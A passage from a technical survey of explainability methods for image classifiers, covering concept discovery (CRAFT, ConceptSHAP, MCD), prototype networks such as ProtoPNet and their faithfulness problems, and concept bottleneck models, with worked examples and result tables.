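Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, also use NMF but prepare the data differently. They start from the images that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because they want to explain the network rather than the labels. They cut these images into square crops and enlarge them. This avoids the grey filling that ACE needs, and modern networks are often trained on crops. CRAFT then averages the activations over each crop to give one row of Z.

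Fel and colleagues argue that averaging also fixes a fault in ICE, which they think treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This objection seems too strong, because ICE uses one dictionary for all locations and would separate the two only if the network's activations for grass differed between the top and the bottom.

CRAFT can also split a concept that is hard to understand into sub-concepts. Late layers tend to merge everything that belongs to a class, so one direction may combine several concepts that are separate in an earlier layer. CRAFT selects the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for the unclear concept, takes their activations from an earlier layer, and factorises them. The user can repeat this until the sub-concepts make sense.

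CRAFT ranks the concepts by their total Sobol indices, a measure from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies each concept's coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network on them, and repeats this many times. A concept's index is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when all the other multipliers are held fixed.

This helps when either of two concepts is enough on its own. In the earlier network, the school-bus logit is 10 × max(wheel, yellow), and both concepts are at 1. Deletion gave each concept a score of zero, but the random multipliers often reduce both at once, so each gets an index of 0.6. The indices add up to 1.2 because each includes their interaction.

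A Sobol index measures a concept's share of the logit's variance, not its share of the logit itself. Variance grows with the square of the contribution, so in the ICE example, where wheel contributes 1 and yellow contributes 4, their indices are about 0.06 and 0.94. The index also ignores direction, so yellow's would still be 0.94 if it lowered the logit by 4. Sobol indices are therefore better for finding the concepts that matter than for explaining how the model arrived at a score. In Fel and colleagues' deletion tests, Sobol indices ranked concepts more faithfully than TCAV scores did.

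Finally, CRAFT shows where a concept is in an image. The coefficients for a new image come from an optimisation, so no simple formula links them to the pixels. CRAFT uses the conditions for the optimum to calculate how each coefficient would respond to a small change in the activations, and an ordinary heatmap method can then trace the coefficient back to the pixels. When a ResNet-50 labelled an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel", the two main concepts were dirt, located on the ground, and ski trousers, located on the spacesuit. People who shovel snow often wear ski trousers, which makes the mistake easier to understand.

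### Tests of CRAFT with people

Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT helps people predict what a network will do. Participants studied images with the network's predictions and explanations of them, then predicted its answers for new images. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who had seen no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. The three tasks involved a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, a classifier of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and a network that confuses two species of fox.

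| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT with heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best ordinary heatmap | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

For huskies and wolves, CRAFT users correctly predicted 91% to 97% of the network's answers in each session, compared with 56% to 66% for people without explanations. For leaves, CRAFT was barely better than the best heatmap. For foxes, no method helped, and people who saw concepts did worse than those who saw no explanation. CRAFT therefore worked best where the network followed a simple rule that a person could learn.

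Another experiment tested concept splitting with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople. Participants saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. Splitting raised laypeople's accuracy from 61% to 67%. Experts improved from 70% to 75%, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants also saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and about 75% of the time they thought the sub-concept suited it better. This preference is limited evidence for splitting, because a narrower group usually resembles its members more closely.

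### Searching for a complete set

A list of important concepts can still explain very little about a network's predictions. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that answers "yes" when an odd number of concepts is present. Someone who knows whether each concept except one is present can only guess the answer. Yeh, Kim and colleagues therefore look for concepts that together are sufficient to predict the network's output.

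Their method adjusts a set of directions until the network can classify images from the concept scores alone. A small additional network converts the scores back into activations, and the original network's later layers turn these into a prediction. The method also favours directions that lie close to a group of image patches, so that people can recognise them, and penalises directions that resemble one another.

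The completeness score is the accuracy achieved this way divided by the network's own accuracy, after subtracting the accuracy of guessing from both. If the network is right 90% of the time, guessing gives 2%, and the concepts alone give 79%, completeness is 77/88, or 0.875. A high score shows that the concepts contain the information needed to tell the classes apart, but the additional network can learn to combine them differently from the original network, so the score doesn't show how the original network uses them.

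ConceptSHAP then divides the completeness score among the concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Suppose wheel alone has a completeness of 0.6, yellow alone has 0.5, and the two together have 0.9. Wheel adds 0.6 if it is added first and 0.4 if it is added second, so its importance is the average, 0.5. Yellow adds 0.5 or 0.3, so its importance is 0.4. The two values add up to the joint score of 0.9. If neither concept were any use without the other, each would get half of the total. Methods that test one concept at a time can miss such pairs.

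Yeh and colleagues tested the search on artificial images with 15 kinds of shape, only five of which determined the labels. Participants looked at the patches closest to each discovered concept and named the shape the patches had in common. They found all five relevant shapes with the new method, compared with an average of 3.9 for PCA, 3.8 for k-means and 3.0 for ACE.

The researchers also applied it to a network that recognises 50 kinds of animal. They searched for 70 concepts and kept 53 after removing near-duplicates. All the classes shared these concepts, so one grass concept helped to explain predictions of squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

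### Concepts with more than one direction

A wheel looks round from the side and like an upright bar from the front, and a network may represent the two views with different directions. ICE would probably list them as two concepts. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) instead allows a concept to be a subspace, which contains every combination of several directions (a plane, in the case of two).

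To find these subspaces, MCD tries to write the activations at each location as a combination of those at a few other locations. It groups activations that can be built from each other, then uses PCA to find the main directions within each group. Any part of an activation that is perpendicular to all the concepts goes into a residual.

The residual makes the contributions add up exactly to the network's logit. In the ICE example, the error of (0.1, 0.2, −0.2) is perpendicular to both wheel and yellow, so MCD would assign it to the residual. With the school-bus weights, the residual contributes 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.9. The total is 1 + 4 + 0.9 + 1 = 6.9, the same as the logit.

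Even if the concepts were random directions, their contributions and the residual's would add up exactly to the logit. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the class's weight vector the concepts cover, as 1 minus the residual's share of its squared length. In the example, the weight vector has a squared length of 11, of which 9 lies in the residual's direction, so the score is only 0.18. The residual still contributed only 0.9 to the logit of 6.9, because the photograph's activations had only a small component in that direction. A low score therefore means that features outside the concepts could strongly affect the logit for other images, even when the residual contributes little for one image.

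In their experiments, Vielhaben and colleagues set the number of concepts so that this score reached 0.5. For one photograph of a police van, the concepts seemed to be windows together with livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings, and tyres. The first two contributed most of the logit, and the residual lowered it.

MCD's concepts are hard for people to tell apart. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, CVPR 2025) introduces an extension called HU-MCD. It divides the images with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects and their parts, then groups the segments and calculates contributions in the same way as MCD. To avoid filling the background with grey, HU-MCD makes the classifier ignore the area outside a segment from the second layer onwards.

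The researchers showed 41 people a highlighted region and five candidate concepts from the same class, much as Zhang and colleagues had done. Participants could also choose several candidates or none.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts rated recognisable | Recognisable and described differently from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% | 61% |
| ACE | 43% | 46% | 38% |
| MCD | 31% | 50% | 38% |

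ACE's result is surprising because people had found the odd one out in 99% of Ghorbani and colleagues' questions about its concepts. But that task only requires the examples of one concept to look alike. Matching also requires the concepts of a class to look different from one another, and ACE's duplicate concepts make that harder.

Vielhaben and colleagues criticised ACE for segmenting images without reference to the network, since the segments might not match anything the network represents. HU-MCD returns to this kind of segmentation, but with better segments. Its developers credit the clearer concepts to SAM, which was trained on outlines that people had approved, so some of the clarity may come from SAM rather than from the explained network. However, HU-MCD still groups the segments by the network's activations, and it did better than ACE and MCD on deletion tests.

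### Three assumptions

ACE, ICE and CRAFT look for concepts in one class at a time. This keeps the list of concepts short and relevant, and images of a single class share enough parts for a pattern to stand out. But they may find "wheel" once for buses and again for vans, with slightly different directions, and the user can't easily tell whether the network treats the two as the same concept. Ten concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would make 10,000 directions in a ResNet-50 layer with only 2,048 channels. Yeh and colleagues instead share concepts between classes, and MCD can use images from one class or from all of them.

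NMF also requires activations that are never negative. Many convolutional networks meet this requirement because they use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Many transformers, now a common alternative, produce some negative activations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a later account of CRAFT, keeps the requirement and notes that any non-negative activation function meets it. The main argument for the requirement is that people can understand an image more easily as a sum of parts than as a mixture of additions and subtractions, and the poor results for PCA support this.

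MCD doesn't require non-negative activations, and Vielhaben and colleagues applied it to a Swin transformer. Another option for transformers is semi-NMF, which keeps the coefficients non-negative but allows negative numbers in the activations and the dictionary.

The third assumption is that the user knows how many concepts to look for. Ghorbani and colleagues used 25 clusters, and Zhang and colleagues used 10 concepts in their human study, but neither number comes from the network. Zhang and colleagues suggest increasing the number until the reconstructed predictions are accurate enough. MCD uses its completeness score in a similar way, and HU-MCD uses the average number of segments per image. These rules are easier to justify than a fixed number, but someone still has to choose the required accuracy, the threshold or the segmentation settings.

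The best number of concepts to extract may also be much larger than a person wants to see. *ConSim* (2025) tested between 3 and 500 concepts on text classifiers, and measured how well a language model could predict a classifier's answers from the explanations. The best number was often very high, probably because the explanations showed only the most important concepts.

### Whether reruns return the same concepts

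NMF doesn't always have a single solution. The bus example has only one, apart from scaling, because the tyre contains no yellow and the side panel contains no wheel. If every location contained some of both, NMF could replace "wheel" with "wheel and a little yellow", adjust the coefficients, and reconstruct the activations equally well. The standard algorithms also start from an initial guess and may stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

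Fel and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, a stability test in *A Holistic Approach* that used subsets of 1,000 images per class. Lower scores mean more stable concepts, and ResNet-50 scored 0.08 with k-means, 0.14 with NMF and 0.38 with PCA. The methods ranked in the same order on two other networks. Although k-means was the most stable of the three, it reconstructed the activations worst.

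The CRAFT paper reports low variance between runs on its tests of concept importance. Two different sets of concepts could score equally well on those tests, so the result doesn't show that CRAFT finds the same concepts each time.

*CPG-PAD* (2026) used semi-NMF in a system that detects attempts to fool face recognition, for example with a printed photograph. Across three settings of the discovery procedure, the average cosine similarity of matching concepts was 97% for the top five, 94% for the top ten, and 84% for all fifteen, compared with 5.5% for random directions. The most useful concepts, such as paper edges and cut holes, always appeared in the top ten. Changing the random seed made no difference because the algorithm always started from the same point, so this result doesn't show whether another starting point would lead to the same concepts.

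With NMF, changing the number of concepts can also change a concept that someone has already named, or split it in two, because NMF calculates a new dictionary each time. With PCA, the first ten directions stay the same when a user requests an eleventh.

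## ProtoPNet: classifying by similarity to learned image parts

Unlike TCAV and the factorisation methods, ProtoPNet (prototypical part network) is itself a classifier. It makes its predictions by comparing parts of the image with learned image parts, called prototypes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) presented it in *This Looks Like That*, and its explanations follow the pattern in the title. For example, it might classify a bird as a red-bellied woodpecker because the bird's head and wing look like those of a red-bellied woodpecker it was trained on. The training images need only a species label, because the network finds the prototypes by itself.

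### From an image to a logit

An ordinary convolutional network first turns the photograph into a feature map, a grid with one vector of activations per location. In Chen and colleagues' bird experiments, the grid has 7 × 7 locations. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for each class, or 2,000 for the 200 bird species. Each prototype is a vector of the same length as those in the feature map.

The network compares every prototype p with the vector z at every location:

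s(z, p) = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here d is the distance between z and p, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when z and p are equal. The score rises as the vectors get closer. The 49 scores for one prototype form its similarity map, and the highest of them is the prototype's score for the image. The final layer computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the prototype scores.

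Suppose the grid has only three locations, which lie over a woodpecker's head, its wing and a branch, with activations (0.9, 0.2), (0.3, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.1). The network has three prototypes: a woodpecker head (0.9, 0.3), a woodpecker wing (0.3, 0.5) and the head of another species, the flicker (0.7, 0.2). The squared distance between the bird's head and the woodpecker-head prototype is 0.01. With ε = 0.0001, the score is log(1.01 / 0.0101) = log 100 = 4.61. The other scores follow in the same way:

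| Prototype | At the head | At the wing | At the branch | Highest score | Weight for "woodpecker" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker head | 4.61 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 4.61 | 1 | 4.61 |
| Woodpecker wing | 1.17 | 2.49 | 1.79 | 2.49 | 1 | 2.49 |
| Flicker head | 3.26 | 1.07 | 1.31 | 3.26 | −0.5 | −1.63 |

The woodpecker logit is 4.61 + 2.49 − 1.63 = 5.47. The flicker class has weights of −0.5, −0.5 and 1, which give a logit of −0.29, so the network predicts "woodpecker". In one real example from Chen and colleagues, a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 on a head prototype and 4.392 on a wing prototype.

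### How the network learns its prototypes

Training has three stages. In the first, the final weights stay fixed at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others, while the convolutional layers and the prototypes change to minimise

classification error + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

The clustering loss, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any location in an image and any prototype of the image's own class, averaged over the training images. The separation loss, Sep, is minus the same average for prototypes of other classes. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two losses. The woodpecker photograph above would contribute 0.01 to the clustering average and −0.04 to the separation average. Minimizing both losses pulls the photograph closer to a woodpecker prototype and pushes it away from the flicker prototype.

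The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest activation vector from the training images of its class. Each prototype then corresponds to a patch of one training photograph, which the user can view. The replacement changes the network slightly, but Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the highest logit exceeds the next highest by enough. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a gap of at least about 14, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions.

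The third stage adjusts the final weights and pushes those for other classes' prototypes towards zero. This is meant to avoid explanations such as "it is a woodpecker because it doesn't look like a flicker". *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) reports that, as a side effect, some of a class's own prototypes end up with negative weights, so a close match to a woodpecker part can count against "woodpecker".

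On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, and it was more accurate with two of the six underlying networks.

### The step that is exact

ProtoPNet's concept-to-output step is exact because the logit is a weighted sum. In the example, the three contributions add up to the full logit of 5.47. Even an unexpected negative weight would appear in the explanation.

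In *Keep the Faith*, however, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) point out that the logit is a weighted sum of the scores but, because of the logarithm, not of the distances. Reducing a squared distance by 0.03 raises the score by 1.35 if the distance starts at 0.04, but by only 0.03 if it starts at 0.61. They propose dropping the logarithm. The logarithm matters only to someone who reads the explanation in terms of distances, since the scores add up with or without it.

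The full sum can also be longer than a user expects. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) counted the prototypes that scored at least a tenth of the image's highest score. For ProtoPNet on birds, the average was 1,348 out of 2,000. But 99.3% of the final weights were practically zero, so about 14 prototypes per class affected the logit. A user could read a list of 14, but a display of the best two or three matches leaves out part of the calculation.

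According to *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of open problems with such models, researchers also consider ProtoPNet interpretable because they take its prototypes to represent meaningful parts of the data. Whether they do has to be tested empirically, and most criticism of ProtoPNet concerns this image-to-concept step. The displayed patch may not contain the pixels that produced the score, and two patches may be close in activation space without looking alike.

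### Close in activation space but not alike

"This looks like that" informs a user only if the network's measure of similarity roughly matches the user's own judgment. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) state that the network should score two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. Training does not enforce this. The losses reward correct labels and suitable distances in activation space, so the convolutional layers can map two very different patches to almost the same vector.

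Hoffmann and colleagues first looked for patches that the network scores as similar but people would not. They computed faint noise that would move a prototype's best match to another part of the image, and added it to bird photographs. The noise changed no colour value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In one photograph, the best match for a head prototype moved from the bird's head to its stomach and scored higher than before. The network still predicted the right species.

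They then tried to move the five highest-scoring prototypes in each of 200 photographs. At least one of the five moved in 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and in 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training the networks on images with such noise reduced these figures to 34% and 27%, but also reduced accuracy on normal photographs by about 20 percentage points. Noise designed to mislead image networks works on most of them, so this experiment shows that the mismatch is possible but not that it is common.

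Their second experiment is closer to ordinary use. They heavily compressed all the images of 100 randomly chosen species and left images of the other 100 unchanged, as could happen if a dataset came from two sources. Three ProtoPNets trained on these images were 80–82% accurate on test images with the same compression, but only 45–50% accurate on the original test images. Prototype scores also fell sharply for patches that look the same to a person. The networks had learned to use traces of compression that people barely notice, while their explanations showed heads and wings. When Hoffmann and colleagues instead compressed training images at random, regardless of species, the gap in accuracy shrank to less than two percentage points.

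In both experiments, the scores were correct, but a user would wrongly infer that a patch showing a wing scored highly because of the wing's visible shape or colour. A user can check this by changing one property of the whole image, such as its colour, and measuring how far the prototype's score falls. But this only shows the effect of properties someone thinks to test, and few people would think to test compression.

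### Heatmaps that point at the wrong pixels

To show where a prototype matches, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest box that contains the top 5% of its values. Each location in the map stands for a square of 32 × 32 pixels. This assumes that the activations at a location depend on the pixels in that square. But convolutional layers combine neighbouring locations, so after many layers the activations at one location may depend on the whole photograph.

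Wolf and colleagues prove with a small network that the enlarged map can be completely wrong. The input is a 3 × 3 image in which the top-left pixel is 1 and the rest are 0. Two convolutional layers each fill every position with the value diagonally above and to the left of it. This moves the signal down and to the right, so only the bottom-right value in the final 2 × 2 map is 1. Enlarging this map highlights the bottom-right corner of the image, although only the top-left pixel had any effect.

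ProtoPFaith, an alternative to ProtoPNet's original heatmaps, uses Shapley values to divide the distance to a prototype among the image's pixels. Calculating these values exactly would take far too long, so ProtoPFaith approximates them. On birds, dogs and chest X-rays, it scored more than 1,000 times as high as the original heatmaps in a test that alters the most important pixels first. The ratio may be this large partly because the original heatmaps scored near zero, so it is better evidence that ProtoPFaith is more faithful than of how faithful it is.

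Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) measured the problem in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. In a deletion test, they blacked out the pixels that a heatmap ranked highest, up to 2% of the image, and recorded how much of the prototype's score remained on average. They compared the enlarged map with PRP, a method that traces the score back through the network's layers, and with randomly chosen pixels. They also tested ProtoTree, a related model that uses a decision tree instead of the weighted sum.

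| Model (ResNet-50, birds) | Enlarged map | PRP | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet: score remaining | 39% | 31% | 77% |
| ProtoTree: score remaining | 98% | 78% | 99% |
| ProtoPNet: prototypes that seem to show background | 2.1% | 1.4% | – |
| ProtoTree: prototypes that seem to show background | 35.4% | 0.5% | – |

For ProtoTree, the enlarged map was hardly better than chance. It also made a third of the prototypes look like branches, leaves or sky, when nearly all of them depended on the bird. The map did much better for ProtoPNet, probably because its photographs were cropped to the bird, which made the map less likely to miss it.

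*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) uses a different test, which changes only the pixels outside the highlighted box. The prototype's score would stay the same if it depended only on what was inside the box. Changes designed to lower the score reduced it by 23.7% on average for ProtoPNet's strongest prototype, and reduced accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2%.

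Sacha and colleagues then changed the training. They ran each image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the box masked, and added a penalty for differences between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles in the training images with grey or noise. Together, these measures reduced the fall in score to 1.7% without lowering accuracy on normal images. Without the penalty, the random rectangles reduced the fall to 5.0% on birds but made no difference on a dataset of cars.

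PRP and ProtoPFaith show more accurately which pixels affect the network's scores, which may depend on pixels scattered across the image. Sacha and colleagues' training changes the network so that each prototype's score depends more on a single image part, which is more useful to someone who wants each prototype to stand for one part.

### PIP-Net and post-hoc prototypes

PIP-Net, which Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes how the network learns its prototypes to address the similarity objection. Each prototype is a channel of the feature map rather than a stored vector, and the network is trained to assign each location to a single channel. During training, it receives two altered versions of the same image patch, for example with different colours, and learns to assign both to the same prototype. This should make the network less sensitive to changes that a person would ignore.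 The final weights can't be negative, so a prototype can only add to a logit.

Schlinge and colleagues compared PIP-Net with ProtoPNet and with ProtoPool, in which classes share prototypes. All three used ResNet-50 and the same data. The conditions differed from those in the original papers, which probably lowered accuracy.

| | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 200 bird species | 70.2% | 67.3% | 74.0% |
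| Accuracy, 196 car models | 82.6% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Prototypes in use, birds | 2,000 | 205 | 858 |
| Prototypes active in one bird image | 1,348 | 168 | 68 |
| Negative weights per positive weight, birds | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0 |

PIP-Net's prototypes also changed least when the researchers slightly altered the brightness, colour, sharpness and compression of the images. But its prototypes overlapped more with the background than ProtoPNet's did, and on a dataset with only ten kinds of animal, it had about 71 active prototypes per image, compared with 16 for ProtoPNet.

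Schlinge and colleagues also tested the original remedy for background prototypes, which is to delete those whose closest training patches come from several classes. On birds, accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, which is less than the variation between runs, and the background overlap hardly changed. The deletion therefore seems to have had little effect, although they infer from the drop in accuracy that the deleted prototypes had mattered.

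All these models require training a new network. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, instead divide the final weights of an existing one. For a class with weight vector v, they look for prototypes p₁ to pₖ such that

v = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

As in the ICE example, the logit is a weighted sum of the averaged activations, so it splits exactly into one contribution per prototype, and the predictions stay the same.

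To find the prototypes, Tan and colleagues apply NMF to the activations of the class's images, as ICE does, and scale the resulting directions so that their sum is as close as possible to v. They then divide the difference between v and this sum among the prototypes so that the heatmap of each addition resembles that of the prototype it is added to.

This last step makes the sum exact, but it can change what the prototypes stand for. In the earlier ICE example, the school-bus weights were (1, 3, −1), and NMF had found wheel = (2, 0, 1) and yellow = (0, 1, 1). The best approximation uses yellow once without any wheel, which leaves a remainder of (1, 2, −2) to distribute. The final "wheel" prototype would consist entirely of weights from this remainder, and only its heatmap would connect it with wheels. MCD avoids this by keeping the remainder separate.

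Tan and colleagues also enlarge the feature map to show where a prototype matches. The contributions they compute are exact for locations in the feature map, but mapping those locations to pixels has the same weakness as in ProtoPNet.

### Prototypes that collapse onto one region

Ten prototypes per class are useful only if they represent different parts. In Schlinge and colleagues' tests, ProtoPNet's strongest prototypes for an image tended to match at nearby locations, and their vectors were similar. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this prototype collapse in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*. An explanation may then present the same evidence several times, for example by listing a bird's head, crown and beak as independent reasons for the prediction.

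They attribute it to neural collapse, a tendency of classifiers late in training to give all examples of a class nearly the same activations. This helps to separate the classes, but if every vector for "woodpecker" approaches a single mean, so do the prototypes closest to them. Taken literally, the argument would mean that the woodpecker's head, its wing and the branch all had the same activations, which doesn't happen in real networks. But it does explain why mild penalties for similar prototypes may fail, since the main training objective keeps making the prototypes more similar.

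Their model, AMP, makes full collapse impossible by requiring a class's prototypes to be perpendicular to one another and of length 1. The score of a location with activations f is

E = σ₁(u₁ · f)² + σ₂(u₂ · f)² + …

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the prototypes, and the σ values are learned weights that are never negative. A prototype whose weight reaches zero drops out, so different classes can have different numbers of prototypes.

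Perpendicular prototypes can still be meaningless. Suppose f = (3, 4) and both weights are 1. With the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), the contributions are 9 and 16. With (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), they are 25 and 0. Both pairs total 25, so the classification does not favor either one, although their explanations are very different. Perpendicularity only guarantees that the prototypes point in different directions. AMP therefore adds penalties for heatmaps that are spread out or that overlap, and whether the prototypes match different parts of the bird depends on these penalties. Jia and colleagues report higher accuracy and more faithful explanations than with earlier prototype models.

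### Crediting a part only with its own pixels

Vision transformers make the location problem worse. They divide an image into patches and use attention to pass information between all of them, so the activations at the bird's head soon contain information about the wing and the background. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested how much prototype models depend on this information from elsewhere in the image. They processed each region named in an explanation without the rest of the image, and let the model classify the bird from the results.

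When given only isolated image regions, a transformer version of ProtoPNet fell from 82.9% to 42.6% accuracy on birds, and ProtoViT, a prototype model designed for transformers, fell from 82.5% to 0.7%. Some of the loss could be due to the unfamiliar input, since neither model had processed isolated regions before. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore retrained the last layers under the same restriction, but accuracy recovered only to 54.3% and 15.4%. In another test, they replaced a region's pixels with a uniform colour. ProtoPNet still attributed 84% of the original evidence to that region, so most of the evidence must have come from elsewhere in the image.

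IsoPartFormer divides the bird into six parts and processes each one separately, then processes them in pairs because some species differ in how two parts go together. It compares every part and every pair with a learned prototype for each class, and adds the results to get that class's logit. If a wing contributes 2 to the logit, that number comes from the wing's pixels alone.

The restriction reduced accuracy on birds only slightly, from 92.6% when attention could connect all the parts to 91.9%. Tomczyk and colleagues also removed parts from images and checked whether those with the largest stated contributions had the largest effect. The rank correlation between stated contribution and effect was 0.94 for their model, compared with 0.17 for ProtoPNet and at most 0.34 for any other model. Much of this advantage follows from the model's design, because removing a part can't affect the scores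 of the other parts.

IsoPartFormer's guarantee has limits. The model uses the whole image to decide which pixels belong to the wing, so the outline of a part can still depend on its surroundings. The guarantee also doesn't cover what evidence the model uses within a part. A wing's contribution could depend on compression traces within the wing, and the explanation would look the same, so Hoffmann and colleagues' objection still applies.

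### What people gain from prototypes

Even if ProtoPNet reasons much as a birdwatcher would, as Chen and colleagues argued, its explanations may not be useful. *HIVE* (2021) measures the usefulness of visual explanations with human participants. It tests whether people can use an explanation to tell a network's correct predictions from its mistakes. For prototype models, it also tests whether people agree with the network about which patches are similar, an agreement that Hoffmann and colleagues questioned. Huang and colleagues object that such studies are laborious and subjective. They score prototypes against labelled bird parts instead, though those scores can't show whether an explanation helps people.

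Tomczyk and colleagues ran a small study of this kind with 33 people. Participants saw explanations of bird classifications, chose the true species from four candidates, and predicted the model's answer. Grad-CAM is an ordinary heatmap method, and PDiscoFormer is a classifier that explains its predictions using object parts.

| Explanation | Chose the true species | Predicted the model's answer |
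|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% |

Someone guessing at random would pick the true species 25% of the time. ProtoViT's prototypes were no better than a heatmap for that task, though they may have helped people predict the model's answer. IsoPartFormer scored highest on both measures, but the only significant difference Tomczyk and colleagues report is between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer. People using ProtoViT were also almost as confident when they chose the wrong species as when they chose the right one.

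## Concept bottleneck models: predicting named concepts first

ProtoPNet learns its image parts from class labels alone, so a person has to work out what each part represents. For a concept bottleneck model, people label the training images with named concepts, such as "red crown" or "striped wing". The network learns to predict these concepts from the image, and then the class from the concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea for modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested it on knee x-rays and photographs of birds.

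The model has the familiar form g(h(x)), but h(x) is now a list of concept scores. Koh and colleagues build one by resizing a layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit per concept, then adding a training loss that penalises the difference between each unit's output and its concept label. New images need no concept labels, because h predicts the scores.

Suppose g computes the school-bus logit as 3 × wheel + 5 × yellow − 4. For a photograph taken at dusk, h gives wheel = 0.9 and yellow = 0.2, so the logit is 2.7 + 1 − 4 = −0.3 and the model does not predict "school bus". If a person sees that the bus is yellow and changes that score to 1, the logit rises to 3.7. Researchers call this manual correction an intervention.

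A correction changes the model's score for a concept but doesn't change anything in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, knee swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it, but correcting a wrong swelling score can still make the model's arthritis grade more accurate.

### Three ways to train the two parts

In independent training, h learns to predict the concept labels from images, and g learns to predict the class from the true concept labels. Sequential training treats h in the same way but trains g on the scores that h predicts, so g can adapt to h's mistakes. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

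class loss + λ × sum of the concept losses

The smaller λ is, the more freely the model can distort the concept scores to improve its class predictions.

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 x-rays labelled with ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and a grade for arthritis severity from 0 to 3. The bird dataset had 11,788 photographs of 200 species, labelled with 112 attributes. The errors for the x-rays are root mean square errors.

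| Training | Severity error, knees | Wrong species, birds | Concept error, knees | Wrong concepts, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The concept errors in the last row come from linear classifiers trained on the ordinary network's activations, much like those used to compute CAVs. Adding the bottleneck lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points on birds and did not lower it on knees.

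Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted concept scores with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model did best once all ten were corrected, because its g was trained on true concept labels. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error.

Corrections also helped on birds, though it took several to make a large difference. In the joint bird model, g receives concept logits. These have no obvious "true" value to insert, so the researchers used extreme values from the training data. Corrections worked better when g received probabilities, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. The bird results are optimistic, because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and every bird of a species has the same attributes.

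### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept score can contain information about the class that the concept's name doesn't describe. Researchers call this leakage.

Suppose a model must distinguish two species of sparrow using the concepts "wing bars" and "striped tail". Half the birds of each species have wing bars, half have a striped tail, and the photographs hide both features. The best estimate for each concept is therefore 0.5, which gives g no information about the species. But h can recognise the species from the bird's head, and joint training can lead it to output (0.51, 0.49) for the first species and (0.49, 0.51) for the second. If g multiplies the difference between the two scores by 1,000, its logit is 20 or −20, and it predicts the species with near certainty.

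The concept loss barely penalizes this. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.6931 per concept, and scores of 0.51 and 0.49 give an average of 0.6933, while the class loss falls from 0.693 to nearly zero. A user sees a confident class prediction and two concepts that are each about 50% likely, neither of which justifies it.

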